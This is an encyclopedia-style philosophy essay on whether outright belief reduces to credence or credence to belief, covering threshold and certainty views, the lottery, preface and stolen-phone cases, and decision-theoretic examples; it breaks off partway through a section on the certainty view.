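# Outright Belief and Credence: Whether Either Reduces to the Other

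## What are outright belief and credence, and what would reducing one to the other mean?

Outright belief is the attitude of taking a proposition to be true, where a proposition is whatever a declarative sentence expresses. A person either believes a proposition or does not. Credence is degree of confidence in a proposition. Philosophers usually represent it by a number from 0 (maximal confidence that the proposition is false) to 1 (maximal confidence that it is true). Most people would say that they have both. For example, someone can believe that a shop is open and be more or less sure of it. Some philosophers hold that believing something outright is just having a certain credence in it, some that credence is itself a kind of belief, and some that the two are separate states of mind. Which view is right affects how two branches of the theory of knowledge fit together. Traditional epistemology,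 as Jackson points out in *The relationship between belief and credence* (2020), treats belief as its fundamental attitude, while formal epistemology, which builds mathematical models of opinion, starts from credence.

### Belief, disbelief and withholding

In everyday English, "I believe so" often signals doubt. In philosophy, calling something a belief implies neither doubt nor reflection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) gives examples such as the belief that we have heads and the belief that a coffee mug is on the desk. People believe a vast number of such things, and only a few can be at the front of the mind at any one time.

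Belief is a propositional attitude, like hope, fear and intention. One person may hope that nuclear fusion is a viable source of energy, while another fears that it is and a third believes that it is. Saying that someone believes it describes how she takes the world to be, and implies nothing about how she feels about it or how good her reasons are.

Epistemologists call belief, disbelief and withholding belief the tripartite model, and none of these attitudes comes in degrees. To disbelieve a proposition is, on the usual account, to believe its negation. To withhold belief is to be undecided, as in Jackson's example in *Belief and Credence* (2019) of whether the number of hairs on her head is even.

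### Credence and the laws of probability

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap distinguished three sorts of concept. "Warm" puts a room in a class, "warmer than" compares two rooms, and a temperature scale gives each room a number. In *Beliefs and Degrees of Belief*, Titelbaum applies the distinction to opinion and asks what a theory would miss if it only classified propositions as believed or disbelieved. His example is a physicist who believes that fusion is viable and that her car will stop when she presses the brake. She bets her life on the brakes whenever she drives to work, but she would not bet it on fusion. After reading about new difficulties in reactor design, she still believes that fusion is viable but is less sure of it. A list of what she believes and disbelieves would not show that she is surer of the brakes than of fusion, or that she has become less sure of fusion.

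Comparisons of confidence would be enough for both of those cases. Numbers become useful when it matters how much more confident someone is in one thing than in another. Suppose you have a job offer that will expire before a university you prefer makes its decision. A friend there tells you that only you and one other candidate remain, and that she is more confident that you will get the job than that the other candidate will. You would want to know how much more confident, because a split of 51 to 49 might not justify turning down the offer you have.

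Critics sometimes object that people do not have numbers in their heads. Titelbaum replies that molecules do not have numbers attached to them either, yet we measure the temperature of gases on a numerical scale. Numerical credences are appropriate if a person's confidence has enough structure for numbers to represent it well, which sometimes it may not. If a person has an exact credence in each of two propositions, they must be more confident of one or equally confident of both. But when the propositions concern unrelated subjects, such as an election and the climate, the person's levels of confidence may not be comparable in this way. Many philosophers therefore allow credences that are vague or that cover a range.

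Probabilism is the norm that rational credences obey the three laws of probability. No credence is below 0. A proposition that is true in every possibility gets credence 1. If two propositions cannot both be true, the credence that one or the other is true equals the sum of the credences in each. So a rational person with credence 0.3 that it will rain has credence 0.7 that it will not. It also follows that she is never more confident of a proposition than of something it entails. For example, she cannot be surer that the Yankees are the best baseball team in New York than that they are a baseball team.

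Early writers often built these laws into the notion of credence, so that incoherent credences were impossible by definition. According to Jackson's *The Cognitive Science of Credence*, most epistemologists now think of credence as something close to ordinary confidence, which real people have and which can be messy and irrational. On this view, the laws are an ideal that people may fail to meet.

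An older definition says that your credence in a proposition is the price at which you would buy or sell a bet that pays $1 if the proposition is true and nothing if it is false. Someone who thinks a restaurant is three times as likely to be open as closed should pay up to 75 cents for such a bet on its being open. But a person may be willing to stake $5.50 on sunshine tomorrow and refuse to stake $550 at the same odds, without being any less confident of the sunshine. Lina Eriksson and Alan Hájek imagined a Zen monk who believes that the mountain across the valley is Everest but would not bet on anything, because he has no preferences. For reasons like these, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Representations of Belief* treats betting prices as a way to measure credence rather than as a definition of it.

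### Sam and the board

Philosophers have long explained actions by citing a belief and a desire. For example, Sam gropes around on his bedside table because he wants his glasses and believes that they are there. MacFarlane (2023), in *Belief*, describes a pair of cases that this kind of explanation does not fully account for. In the first, Sam walks along a narrow board over a shallow ditch because his lunch is on the other side and he believes that the board will get him across. In the second, the board spans a chasm a hundred metres deep. It would now be foolish to cross, even though Sam still wants his lunch, still believes that he would get across, and is no more likely to slip than before, since MacFarlane stipulates that heights do not unnerve him.

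Decision theory explains the difference with two sets of numbers, Sam's credences and his utilities. His utilities represent how strongly he desires each outcome. Crossing safely and having lunch has utility 1, staying put without lunch and falling into the ditch each have −1, and falling into the chasm has −1000. The expected utility of an act is the average utility of its possible outcomes, each weighted by the agent's credence that the act would lead to it. According to the standard theory, a rational agent chooses an act whose expected utility is at least as high as any other's.

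Suppose Sam's credence that he will not fall is 0.99. Crossing the ditch then has an expected utility of 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−1) = 0.98, and crossing the chasm has an expected utility of 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−1000) = −9.01. Staying put has a utility of −1 in both cases, so he should cross the ditch but not the chasm. If his credence were 0.999, he should cross both.

| Credence of not falling | Crossing the ditch | Crossing the chasm | Staying put |
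|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.98 | −9.01 | −1 |
| 0.999 | 0.998 | −0.001 | −1 |

With these utilities, trying to cross the chasm is worthwhile only if Sam's credence that he will get across is above about 0.998. Any credence above zero is enough for the ditch, because falling in is no worse than going without lunch. Someone told only that Sam believes he will get across could not work out whether his credence is above 0.998, and so could not work out whether he should try to cross the chasm.

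One might reply that Sam's other beliefs differ between the two cases, since over the chasm he believes that a fall would seriously harm him. MacFarlane answers that this belief is not enough to explain why he should stay put, because he could believe this and still sensibly cross if there were guardrails or if he were extremely sure of his balance. The explanation also needs a belief about how likely he is to fall, such as that the chance is 1%. If having this belief is just having a credence, the reply relies on credence after all. If it is an ordinary belief, Sam can have it only if he has the concept of probability, but crossing could be irrational even for someone who lacked that concept.

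This last step is open to dispute, because a philosopher who thinks that credence is belief about probability will either credit such a person with a simple concept of probability or deny that he has credences. MacFarlane says that he is assuming the decision-theoretic picture and lacks the space to defend it adequately. The case does establish that something in Sam's mind must register how likely a fall is, but not whether the grading is in the attitude (he is confident to degree 0.99) or in what he believes (that his chance of staying on the board is 99%). It is not evidence against outright belief, which Sam has in both cases, but it raises the question of what outright belief contributes once credence and utility have explained what he should do. Philosophers call this the Bayesian challenge.

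### Three senses of "reduce"

When philosophers say that one thing reduces to another, they usually mean that the second is more basic and that the first depends on it or consists in it. Jackson distinguishes three ways to make this precise.

On the simplest reading, to say that belief reduces to credence is to say that believing a proposition is the same state as having a certain credence in it. But identity is symmetric, and reduction is supposed to run in one direction. Van Riel, in *The Concept of Reduction*, illustrates the puzzle with water: if water reduces to H2O, then H2O does not reduce to water, yet the two are identical. Similarly, if believing it will rain is the same state as having a credence above 0.9 that it will rain, the identity alone doesn't make the credence more basic than the belief. Adding that every belief is a credence while low credences are not beliefs doesn't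 help much, because it only makes belief the narrower category, and a narrower category need not be less basic. Van Riel's solution appeals to explanation: facts about H2O explain facts about water, and not the reverse. A philosopher who wants to say that credence is more basic needs some addition of this kind.

Supervenience is a relation of covariation: belief supervenes on credence if no two people could differ in what they believe without also differing in some credence. Belief can supervene on credence without credence supervening on belief. With a fixed threshold for belief of 0.9, a person's credence could rise from 0.92 to 0.95 without changing her beliefs, but her beliefs could not change unless a credence did. Covariation may be only a sign of dependence, as the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Supervenience* notes, and that worry is one reason philosophers now more often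 turn to grounding. Two distinct states could covary perfectly without either producing or constituting the other, and anyone who defines reduction as supervenience has to count such a pair as a case of reduction.

Belief is grounded in credence if people believe what they do in virtue of their credences. In *The Tale of Bella and Creda*, Sturgeon says that the belief "comes for free" once the credence is in place. Philosophers generally take grounding to imply that belief supervenes on credence, and also that credence explains belief rather than the reverse. This reading of reduction best fits talk of one attitude coming "first".

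The direction of reduction matters because, Sturgeon argues, at most one of the two reductions is true of us. Suppose both were true of someone, so that she believes things by having high credence in them and has credences by believing things about probability. If she believes that it will rain, she has a high credence in rain, say 0.95, and so believes that the probability of rain is 0.95. But that is also a belief, so she must have a high credence in it, and therefore a further belief about *its* probability, and so on without end. No human being has such an endless series of opinions. The argument applies only where each single belief or credence matches a single state of the other kind, and Sturgeon allows that it does not apply to views on which one attitude depends on the overall pattern of the other.

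All three of these relations hold between states of mind, so establishing one is a different task from analysing a word or a concept. Even if "she has credence 0.7 in rain" meant the same as some sentence about what she believes, that would not show which state is more basic. Schwarz, in *Are credences beliefs about probability?* (2026), grants for the sake of argument that every report of a credence translates into a report of a belief about probability. But perhaps, he says, we can understand what it is to have that belief only by way of credence, in which case the translation would succeed without reducing credence to anything. A reduction can also hold without a translation. Water is H2O, though people used the word "water" competently for centuries without knowing any chemistry.

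### Descriptive and normative questions

Jackson divides the descriptive part of the subject into three questions. Do belief and credence both exist? If they do, does either reduce to the other? And how far can they diverge? The third question stays open even if neither reduces to the other, because belief and high credence might be distinct states that always occur together, or a person might be able to believe something while having a low credence in it.

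The threshold view is the descriptive claim that to believe a proposition is to have a credence in it above some threshold. It differs from the Lockean thesis, a norm on which one ought to believe a proposition exactly when one's rational credence in it is high enough. (Richard Foley named the thesis after John Locke, in whose work he found the idea.) Someone who believes a proposition in which she has a low credence is a counterexample to the threshold view but not to the Lockean thesis, which implies only that she is irrational. A philosopher who thinks that belief and credence are separate states can therefore accept the Lockean thesis, but must reject the threshold view.

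The two claims are harder to combine than they look. If believing something simply is having a credence of at least 0.9 in it, then nobody could break the rule "believe a proposition exactly when your credence in it is at least 0.9", because anyone whose credence is that high already has the belief and anyone whose credence is lower lacks it. Jackson concludes that a norm connecting belief with high credence is informative only if people can violate it, and that defenders of such norms may therefore be unable to stay neutral on the descriptive questions.

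People can violate the version that mentions *rational* credence, so it needs slightly more care. Suppose someone's evidence warrants a credence of 0.5 in a proposition, but she is overconfident and has a credence of 0.95. On the threshold view she believes the proposition, and according to the Lockean thesis she ought not to. But her only fault is that her credence is too high, which the norms for credence already forbid, so the norm for belief adds nothing. One could avoid this result by setting two thresholds, a lower one for having a belief and a higher one for having it rationally, but Jackson knows of no one who defends this.

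### The main positions

The answers that philosophers have given to the descriptive questions fall into a few groups.

- The credence-first view holds that outright belief reduces to facts about credence. Its two best-known forms are the threshold view and the certainty view, on which believing a proposition is having credence 1 in it, usually relative to a context.
- The belief-first view holds that credence reduces to facts about outright belief. For Moon and Jackson (2020), in *Credence*, the degree of a credence lies in the content of what a person believes, whereas Kauss, in *Credence as doxastic tendency* (2020), identifies credence with a tendency toward believing, and Kenny Easwaran derives it from the whole pattern of a person's beliefs.
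- Comparativism holds that numerical credences only represent more basic comparisons, such as being more confident of rain than of snow.
- Dualism holds that belief and credence both exist and that neither reduces to the other.
- Eliminativism holds that one of the two, or both, does not exist. Richard Jeffrey was sympathetic to doing without outright belief, while *Doxastic Gradualism Without Credences* (2025) proposes to do without credence and to treat confidence as a feeling.
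- Schwarz holds that the debate is confused, because it takes for granted that there is an ungraded state of belief in addition to the graded one.

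## Is outright belief just credence above a threshold?

On the threshold view, believing a proposition is just having a high enough credence in it. Mark Kaplan, who rejects the view, compared belief on this account to being a millionaire. Someone with a million dollars need do nothing more to be a millionaire. Likewise, if the threshold is 0.95, someone whose credence in rain is 0.97 need do nothing more to believe that it will rain.

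The threshold view explains why people are generally confident of what they believe, and how they can be surer of some beliefs than of others. It also partly answers the Bayesian challenge, because if a belief consists in a credence, the two are not rival explanations of what someone does. Foley, the view's best-known defender, held that people would still need the coarser category of belief. A jury has to find for one side or the other, and someone who asks a question often wants a yes or a no, not a number. He also thought the threshold view implies the Lockean thesis. If believing something is being sufficiently confident of it, it is rational to believe it exactly when it is rational to be that confident.

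### Where the threshold lies

If the threshold is 0.95, someone whose credence rises from 0.949 to 0.951 acquires a belief, though hardly anything about her has changed. Critics charge that any such number is arbitrary. A common reply is that "believe" is vague, like "bald". No exact number of hairs separates bald men from the rest, yet whether a man is bald depends only on his hair. Foley accepted a vague threshold and added that a theorist who wants a sharp one can stipulate it.

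Stipulating a threshold is harmless in a mathematical model, but it can't settle what belief is, since it only records a decision about how to use a word. Vagueness explains why there is no sharp line, but not why the blurred region should lie around 0.95 rather than 0.7. Ted Shear and Branden Fitelson have proposed a less obviously arbitrary threshold for rational belief, the inverse of the golden ratio (about 0.618). Jackson suggests that a threshold theorist could adopt it for belief itself.

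Other philosophers let the threshold move with the context. Dorst, in *Lockeans Maximize Expected Accuracy*, compares believing to being flat, busy or heavy. A road is flat if it is flat enough for the purposes at hand, but its flatness is still nothing over and above its shape. A moving threshold looks less arbitrary, but two people with the same credences could then differ in what they believe because more is at stake for one of them. Belief would no longer supervene on credence alone. A threshold theorist who finds this unacceptable has to accept a different consequence, which Lee (2014) draws. If very strong evidence always makes high confidence rational, then it also makes belief rational, however much is at stake.

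Another question is what quantity the threshold applies to. Williamson (2020), in *Knowledge, Credence, and the Strength of Belief*, complains that "degree of belief" is ambiguous. Goodman, in *Degrees of confidence are not subjective probabilities*, assumes that to be confident of something is to have a degree of confidence above a threshold set by context, but he disputes the usual view that these degrees are probabilities. If he is right, some threshold view could still be true, but the assumption in the arguments below that confidence adds up as probabilities do would need defending.

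### Deriving a threshold from accuracy

Dorst gives a principled way to find a threshold. He works in epistemic utility theory, a research programme that tries to derive norms of rationality from the aim of having accurate opinions. Suppose that believing a truth is worth R, believing a falsehood costs W, and having no belief either way is worth 0. Someone with credence c in a proposition can then work out the expected worth of believing it:

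c × R − (1 − c) × W

This is positive exactly when c is greater than W/(R + W). If R = 1 and W = 4, the threshold is 4/5, or 0.8. With a credence of 0.85, believing has an expected worth of 0.85 − 0.60 = 0.25, and with a credence of 0.75 it has an expected worth of 0.75 − 1 = −0.25. If a false belief costs only twice what a true one is worth, the threshold falls to two thirds, and if it costs 99 times as much, it rises to 0.99. (Kenny Easwaran proved the result before Dorst did, and uses it in reverse, to construct credences from beliefs.)

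The penalty W for a false belief has to be larger than the reward R for a true one. Otherwise, for someone about to toss a fair coin, believing both that it will land heads and that it will land tails would be at least as good as believing neither, since one belief would be true and the other false, for a total of R − W. Dorst takes it as obvious that she should believe neither, so the threshold is above one half.

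The derivation also assumes that R and W are the same for every proposition and that the worth of a set of beliefs is the sum of the worths of its members. Dorst does not require in advance that a person's beliefs fit together logically. Each belief is a separate bet on the truth, and betting on each part of a conjunction does not settle whether to bet on the conjunction itself. Isaac Levi and Patrick Maher had earlier asked what one should believe given one's epistemic values, but they required closure from the start. According to Dorst, only that requirement kept them from arriving at the Lockean thesis.

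The formula gives the threshold a meaning. A person who sets a high threshold minds error much more than she minds having no opinion, and two people who disagree about the threshold disagree about how bad error is compared with having no opinion. Someone who thought 0.8 was arbitrary may still think the same of the ratio of 4 to 1.

### Lotteries and prefaces

Henry Kyburg's lottery paradox begins with a fair lottery of 100 tickets, exactly one of which will win. For each ticket, a rational person's credence that it will lose is 0.99. If the threshold is 0.95, the Lockean thesis implies that she ought to believe each of these propositions. By closure, she ought also to believe their conjunction, that every ticket will lose. But she is certain that one ticket will win, so she ought to believe a contradiction.

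The problem arises well before the hundredth ticket. Her credence that the first four tickets will all lose is 0.96, which is enough for belief, but her credence that the first six will all lose is 0.94, which is not. Raising the threshold does not avoid the problem, because for any threshold t below 1, a lottery with more than 1/(1 − t) tickets produces the same result. A threshold of 0.999, for example, fails with 1,001 tickets. Many philosophers conclude that she should believe only that each ticket will very probably lose, not that it will lose.

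David Makinson's preface paradox concerns an author who has carefully researched every claim in her book. Suppose the book makes 500 claims, her credence in each is 0.99, and, for simplicity, the claims are independent. Her credence that they are all true should be 0.99^500, or about 0.007. Her credence that the book contains at least one mistake should be about 0.993, and she might well admit this in the preface. Yet it seems that she ought to believe each claim, and then, by closure, she ought to believe that they are all true.

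Jackson explains that the lottery and preface paradoxes challenge different halves of the Lockean thesis. If one should not believe that a lottery ticket will lose, then high credence is not *sufficient* for rational belief. If the author in the preface case should believe that all her claims are true, then high credence is not *necessary* for it. So a philosopher who gives up only the condition that one paradox challenges still faces the other paradox.

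### The stolen phone

Both paradoxes, as usually told, rely on closure, which a Lockean can reject. Buchak's *Belief, Credence, and Norms* describes a case that does not need it. You leave a seminar room to get a drink, and when you return someone has stolen your phone. Only Jake and Barbara were in the room. You hardly know either of them, but you know, say, that men are ten times more likely than women to steal phones. Men then commit ten of every eleven such thefts, so your credence that Jake did it should be 10/11, or about 0.91. If you had to bet, you should bet on Jake. But Buchak thinks you should not *believe* he took it. She thinks he could fairly protest that you have no evidence about him in particular.

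Suppose instead that men and women are equally likely to steal, and that a witness who is right 90% of the time says she saw Jake take the phone. Your credence that he did it should be 0.90, slightly lower than in the first case, yet it seems you can rationally believe it. No single threshold can account for both verdicts, because any threshold low enough to allow belief in this case would also allow it in the first. Letting the threshold vary with the stakes doesn't help either, because the harm of losing the phone and the harm of wrongly suspecting Jake are the same in this case as in the first.

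| Case | Proposition | Credence | Verdict | Claim at risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery | Ticket 1 will lose | 0.99 | Do not believe it | High credence is sufficient |
| Preface | All 500 claims are true | 0.007 | Believe it | High credence is necessary |
| Phone, statistic | Jake took it | 0.91 | Do not believe it | High credence is sufficient |
| Phone, witness | Jake took it | 0.90 | Believe it | None |

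Buchak uses a pair of cases from the law of evidence to test whether a statistical credence is more fragile, in that new evidence would shift it further, and finds that it is not. In one case, a bus has hit a car, and the only evidence about who operated it is that the Blue Bus Company runs 80% of the buses of that colour. In the other, two companies run equal numbers of the buses, and a witness who is right 75% of the time identifies the Green Bus Company. In each case, another independent witness, also right 75% of the time, then names the other company. The credence based on the statistic falls from 0.80 to 0.57, and the one based on the first witness falls from 0.75 to 0.50.

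Buchak suspects that the difference has to do with causes. Jake may look guilty because he stole the phone, in which case he would not look guilty if he hadn't stolen it. But he would be a man either way. Both facts can raise your credence in his guilt by the same amount, and in general one can't tell causation from correlation from a set of probabilities. A Lockean might reply that the difference lies in your credences about what would have happened if Jake were innocent. Buchak doubts that a rational person needs such credences, and adds that this reply would make rational credences far more complex than philosophers usually suppose.

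### From what one ought to believe to what belief is

Buchak says she is concerned with how rational belief relates to rational credence, and does not directly address how the two mental states themselves are related. Her case can still count against the threshold view in either of two ways.

One argument against the threshold view starts from its claim that belief and high credence are the same state. If believing that Jake took the phone just is having a credence of at least 0.9 that he did, you cannot be right to have the credence but wrong to have the belief, just as you cannot be entitled to own a million dollars but not to be a millionaire. Anyone who accepts Buchak's verdicts must therefore reject the threshold view as well as the Lockean thesis.

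The other argument against the threshold view doesn't rely on norms. Jackson observes that the lottery, preface and phone cases count against the view if they describe people who are psychologically possible. If a phone owner could be 0.91 confident that Jake did it, with that confidence meeting the threshold, and still not have made up her mind, then the view is false, whether or not she is being reasonable. The threshold theorist has to describe her differently, perhaps as believing that Jake took the phone but being unwilling to accuse him. Similarly, the theorist can say that the author in the preface case believes each of her claims without believing a 500-part conjunction that she has never considered.

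The second redescription doesn't seem strained to me, but accepting the first requires an independent reason to think the owner is withholding an accusation rather than a belief.

### What Lockeans say in reply

Many Lockeans, including Foley and Kyburg, reject closure under conjunction. Small risks of error add up, so if two beliefs each have credence 0.95, the credence in their conjunction may be as low as 0.90. On this view, a person who believes each of many claims need not believe that all of them are true. This is plausible for the author in the preface paradox, and it means that the player in the lottery paradox does not have to believe a contradiction.

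Even if she rejects closure, her beliefs are still inconsistent, because she believes of each ticket that it will lose and also believes that one will win. Easwaran and Fitelson therefore argue that a rational person can have inconsistent beliefs. The threshold does limit how small an inconsistent set of beliefs can be. If some beliefs cannot all be true, their probabilities of being false must add up to at least 1. With a threshold of 0.95, each belief has at most a 0.05 probability of being false, so an inconsistent set must contain at least 20 beliefs. A Lockean with that threshold never believes both a proposition and its negation, and showing that three or four of her beliefs conflict still gives her a reason to drop one.

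Philosophers who want to keep both closure and consistency have to change the rule for belief. Some raise the threshold to 1. Hannes Leitgeb's stability theory instead requires a credence that stays high when certain kinds of new information come in.

Neither rejecting closure nor allowing inconsistent beliefs helps with the phone case, which involves a single proposition. Raising the threshold to 1 does help, as Jackson notes, because a credence of 0.91 is then too low for belief. But so is the credence of 0.90 that rests on the witness, so this reply gives up Buchak's other verdict. Lockeans who keep a lower threshold can accept that bare statistics can justify belief. In Dorst's everyday examples, people told that there is a 70% chance of rain say that they think it will rain, and a professor who knows only that 90% of students get good grades in a class may tell a student that she thinks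 he will find it manageable. Buchak can grant this, because she claims only that statistics *sometimes* fail to support belief when they support a high credence.

In the phone case, unlike the rain and class cases, believing what the statistic supports would mean thinking ill of a particular man because of his sex. Perhaps the belief seems wrong for that reason, and not because there is too little evidence. But Buchak also has an example in which nobody is accused. Kelly is on a game show where a contestant who hates her will choose the winner, so she is 0.95 confident that she won't win. She then learns that a fair lottery with 100 tickets will decide it instead. Her credence that she won't win rises to 0.99, but according to Buchak she stops believing it and believes only that she will almost certainly not win. Buchak expects some readers to be torn about this, and for them she returns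 to Jake, which suggests that the intuition is weaker when nobody is accused.

A few philosophers instead deny that a bare statistic justifies a high credence. Buchak assumes only that one may match one's credence to a known frequency when one has no evidence about a narrower or competing group. To escape her argument this way, a Lockean would have to deny that such matching is even permissible.

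### Is belief weak?

Much of this dispute depends on when it is natural to say that someone believes something. In *Belief is weak*, Hawthorne, Rothschild and Spectre argue that the ordinary standard for belief is much lower than philosophers suppose. They reject "entitlement equality", the thesis that one needs the same evidence to believe something as to assert it. "It's raining, but I'm not sure it's raining" sounds wrong, whereas "I believe it's raining, but I'm not sure it's raining" sounds fine. Similarly, they think it reasonable to believe that a ticket with a one in a hundred chance of winning will lose, even if one could not properly assert that it will.

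They also appeal to neg-raising, the pattern by which "I don't think she's coming" usually means that I think she is *not* coming. "Want" behaves the same way, but stronger expressions such as "need" and "be certain" do not, which suggests that "think" and "believe" are also weak. In another example, which they credit to Jeremy Goodman, three horses have a 45%, 28% and 27% chance of winning a race. It seems fine to say "I think horse A will win", although horse A is more likely to lose than to win.

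If they are right, the lottery is less of a problem for Lockeans, because people ordinarily do believe that their tickets will lose. But the horse race is a problem for a fixed threshold, because a threshold below 0.45 would mean that everyone believes, of every fair coin, both that it will land heads and that it will land tails. Dorst therefore lets R and W vary with the proposition and the context. Suppose Steve has 480 tickets in a lottery of 1,000, and 520 other people have one each. With R = 1 and W = 2, the threshold is two thirds, and nobody who knows the numbers believes that Steve will win. But once someone asks, "Who do you think will win?", an answer is expected, and naming the wrong person is less bad. If W drops to 0.923, the threshold is just below 0.48, and "I think Steve will win" becomes true.

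If Peterson holds all 520 remaining tickets, people answer the same question with "Peterson". If Steve has only five tickets and 995 other people have one each, he is still the most likely winner, but most people would say that they have no idea. Dorst can explain this, because for people to believe that Steve will win, the threshold would have to fall to 0.005, and W would have to be 1/199 of R. He also constrains how R and W may vary, so that a rational person never believes both a proposition and its negation, even when one of the thresholds is below one half. On this view, a person's beliefs are her best guesses about whatever questions matter in the context.

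With this much freedom, some choice of thresholds might fit any set of beliefs. Dorst concedes that the variable thesis has very little content on its own, but argues that it gains content from the account of how questions and priorities set R and W. That is a fair reply for the lottery examples, where the question clearly changes, but the account is informative only to the extent that we can tell independently what matters in a context.

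Clarke (2022), in *Strong Belief is Ordinary*, disputes the linguistic evidence. He follows Jason Stanley in holding that "I believe" often works as a hedge, which softens a claim about, say, the weather without reporting a state of mind. He also points out that many people have the opposite intuition about lottery tickets, and that the lottery paradox may seem compelling because we have both intuitions. Neg-raising also varies between languages in ways that seem to have little to do with the mind. For example, the English verb "hope" exhibits it, but the German *hoffen* does not. Rothschild has since conceded that the argument from neg-raising does not work as originally stated, though he still finds the pattern suggestive.

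Clarke's main objection is that English has other ways to attribute belief. He found phrases such as "has concluded that", "is satisfied that", "maintains that" and "holds that" by comparing translations of a verse in Paul's letter to the Romans, and checked that people use them today in blogs, court opinions and sports reporting. None shows neg-raising. One can say without contradiction that Tim thinks a right turn is legal but is not satisfied that it is, or that he has concluded that it is legal but is not certain. So even if "believe" is weak, ordinary speakers also have a notion of an attitude stronger than thinking something likely and weaker than certainty. One might object that "has concluded" attributes a belief together with a history of weighing evidence. Clarke replies that the ordinary notion of strong belief may well be complex in this way.

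Clarke thinks that cases like the horse race are peculiar because everyone assumes the evidence is inconclusive. When nobody can do better than guess, asking for someone's opinion is asking for a guess, but it does not follow that belief is never more than a guess. A threshold theorist could accept both kinds of attitude and give each its own threshold. She would then have to explain the stronger one, which is what most philosophers in this debate mean by "outright belief", and the phone case would raise the same problem for it.

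### Dorst's argument for a reduction

So far, Dorst's result is a norm about what a rational person with given credences would believe. He argues that it also supports a claim about what belief is. Suppose a philosopher called Billy announces the discovery of a new mental attitude, "thredence", which one has towards a proposition exactly when one's credence in it is at least 0.3 and less than 0.4. Billy has only named a range of credence. Dorst argues that we should posit an attitude only if it helps to explain, predict or make sense of what people do, and that thredence cannot help, because anyone who knows a person's credences can work out her thredences. If the Lockean thesis is true, a rational person's beliefs can likewise be worked out from her credences and the priorities of her context, so positing belief as a further attitude would not help either.

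One objection is that real people are not ideally rational, and may need beliefs precisely because they cannot keep track of exact credences. Dorst answers that philosophers already use collections of ideally rational minds to represent people who are not ideally rational. For instance, they can represent someone with no exact credence in rain by a set of credence functions that give rain different probabilities. He argues that if none of the ideal minds in the collection has irreducible beliefs, neither does the person they represent. But the dispute concerns people who believe something against their own credences, and a dualist will not grant that such collections capture everything about them.

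Another objection is that a true belief is completely correct, whereas a credence of 0.98 in a truth could have been closer to 1. Dorst compares this to an exam on which 98 points earn an A. The student could have had a better score but not a better grade, and no one concludes that grades are something over and above scores. The comparison works well against this objection, but it does not help with the phone case, because a student who deserves 98 points deserves the A, whereas Buchak claims that one can deserve the credence without deserving the belief.

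The accuracy result also leaves open which way the reduction should run, because matching beliefs with credences does not by itself make either more basic. Easwaran starts from the same theorem and treats beliefs as fundamental. Dorst's argument favours credence because it assumes that credences explain things and beliefs do not, so a philosopher who thinks beliefs explain something credences cannot has no reason to accept its conclusion.

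Dorst agrees that philosophers have wanted an attitude that obeys closure, rules out the alternatives and can serve as a premise in reasoning. He thinks that being sure, rather than believing, is that attitude, and he identifies being sure with having credence 1.

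## Is outright belief credence one?

On the certainty view, belief is credence 1. Dorst instead identifies credence 1 with being sure and takes belief to be weaker. Clarke notes in *Belief Is Credence One (In Context)* (2013) that most discussions reject the certainty view quickly, and he thinks they are wrong to do so. The view is about strong belief, which Greco, in *How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Love Probability 1*, describes as a state that feels just like knowing to the person in it.

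### What the certainty view explains

If a person has credence 1 in each of two propositions, she has credence 0 that the first is false and the same credence that the second is false. By the laws of probability, her credence that at least one is false cannot exceed the sum of these, so her credence in the conjunction is also 1. The same holds for any finite number of propositions. So if belief is credence 1, anyone with coherent credences satisfies closure. Her beliefs are also consistent, because the probabilities of falsehood in an inconsistent set must add up to at least 1, and hers add up to 0. No threshold below 1 guarantees either result, which is why lotteries and prefaces are a problem for Lockeans.

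Greco adds that the view explains what people are willing to assert. Before the draw, you can properly say that your lottery ticket will lose "with at least 99% probability", but not simply that it will lose. One would expect this if asserting something requires believing it and believing it requires credence 1.

Wedgwood (2012), in *Outright Belief*, reaches a similar conclusion from the role of belief in action. To believe something is, roughly, to take it for granted when deciding what to do. Suppose two options are equally good if a proposition is true, but one is far worse if it is false. Someone with even a slight credence that it is false should choose the safer option for that reason, and in doing so she does not take the proposition for granted. Dodd (2016), in *Belief and certainty*, argues from what a belief represents. Believing that it is raining means representing the world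 as rainy, without allowing that it might be dry, but having any credence above 0 that it is dry means regarding that as possible. One could reply that people often have a slight credence in something and still leave it out of their reasoning.

Even if belief requires credence 1, credence 1 may not be enough for belief. If a process will pick a real number between 0 and 1 at random, your credence that it won't pick exactly 0.5 should be 1, but the same is true of every other number in that range, and it will pick one of them. Weatherson (2016), in *Games, Beliefs and Credences*, gives an example without infinities. Two players each choose a green or a red card. If both choose red they get nothing, and otherwise they get $1 each. Both are rational, both know this, both know that they know it, and so on. Their positions are the same, so let x be the probability that each chooses green. Green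 is worth $1 for certain and red is worth x dollars. If x were less than 1, a rational player would be sure to choose green, so x must be 1.

Yet Weatherson argues that neither player can know that the other will choose green. If one player knew this, red would be worth as much to her as green, and she would have no reason to choose green. The other player is in the same position, so nobody could know what he will do. People should not believe what they know they cannot know, so each player should have credence 1 that the other will choose green but should not believe it. One might object that green is still safer, because it never does worse than red. Weatherson replies that red does worse only if the other player chooses red, and that players who knew this would not happen would have no reason to guard against it.

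A defender of the certainty view can allow for such cases by saying that believing a proposition means ruling out every possibility in which it is false. Anyone who does this has credence 1 in the proposition, but a person can have credence 1 without ruling out every such possibility. Greco accordingly says that belief *requires* credence 1.

### Three objections

People are surer of some of their beliefs than of others. In Wedgwood's example, you may believe both that Dushanbe is the capital of Tajikistan and that 1 + 1 = 2, but be more confident of the sum. Then your credence in the claim about Dushanbe is less than 1, even though you believe it.

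Credence 1 also seems to justify absurd bets. Greco looks at his computer, sees that it is 9:55, and believes it. If his credence were 1, a bet that pays him a penny if it is 9:55 and kills him if it is not would have an expected value of one penny, and he ought to take it. He would refuse, since the clock might be wrong.

Ordinary updating can never lower a credence of 1. Under the standard rule, conditionalization, a person who learns E sets her new credence in a proposition A to her old credence in A and E together, divided by her old credence in E. If her old credence in A was 1 and her old credence in E was above 0, these two numbers are equal, so her credence in A stays at 1. If she had ruled E out, both numbers are 0 and her new credence is undefined. The certainty view therefore seems to imply that nobody could ever learn that she was mistaken.

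### Changing what one takes seriously

Suppose Ana believes that the pharmacy down the road is open. It occasionally shuts early, and when she takes this into account, her credence that it is open is 0.98. One evening she wants toothpaste. Getting it is worth 1 to her, a wasted walk is worth −1, and staying at home is worth 0. The expected utility of going is 1 if her credence is 1, and 0.98 − 0.02 = 0.96 if her credence is 0.98. Both are greater than 0, so she should go in either case.

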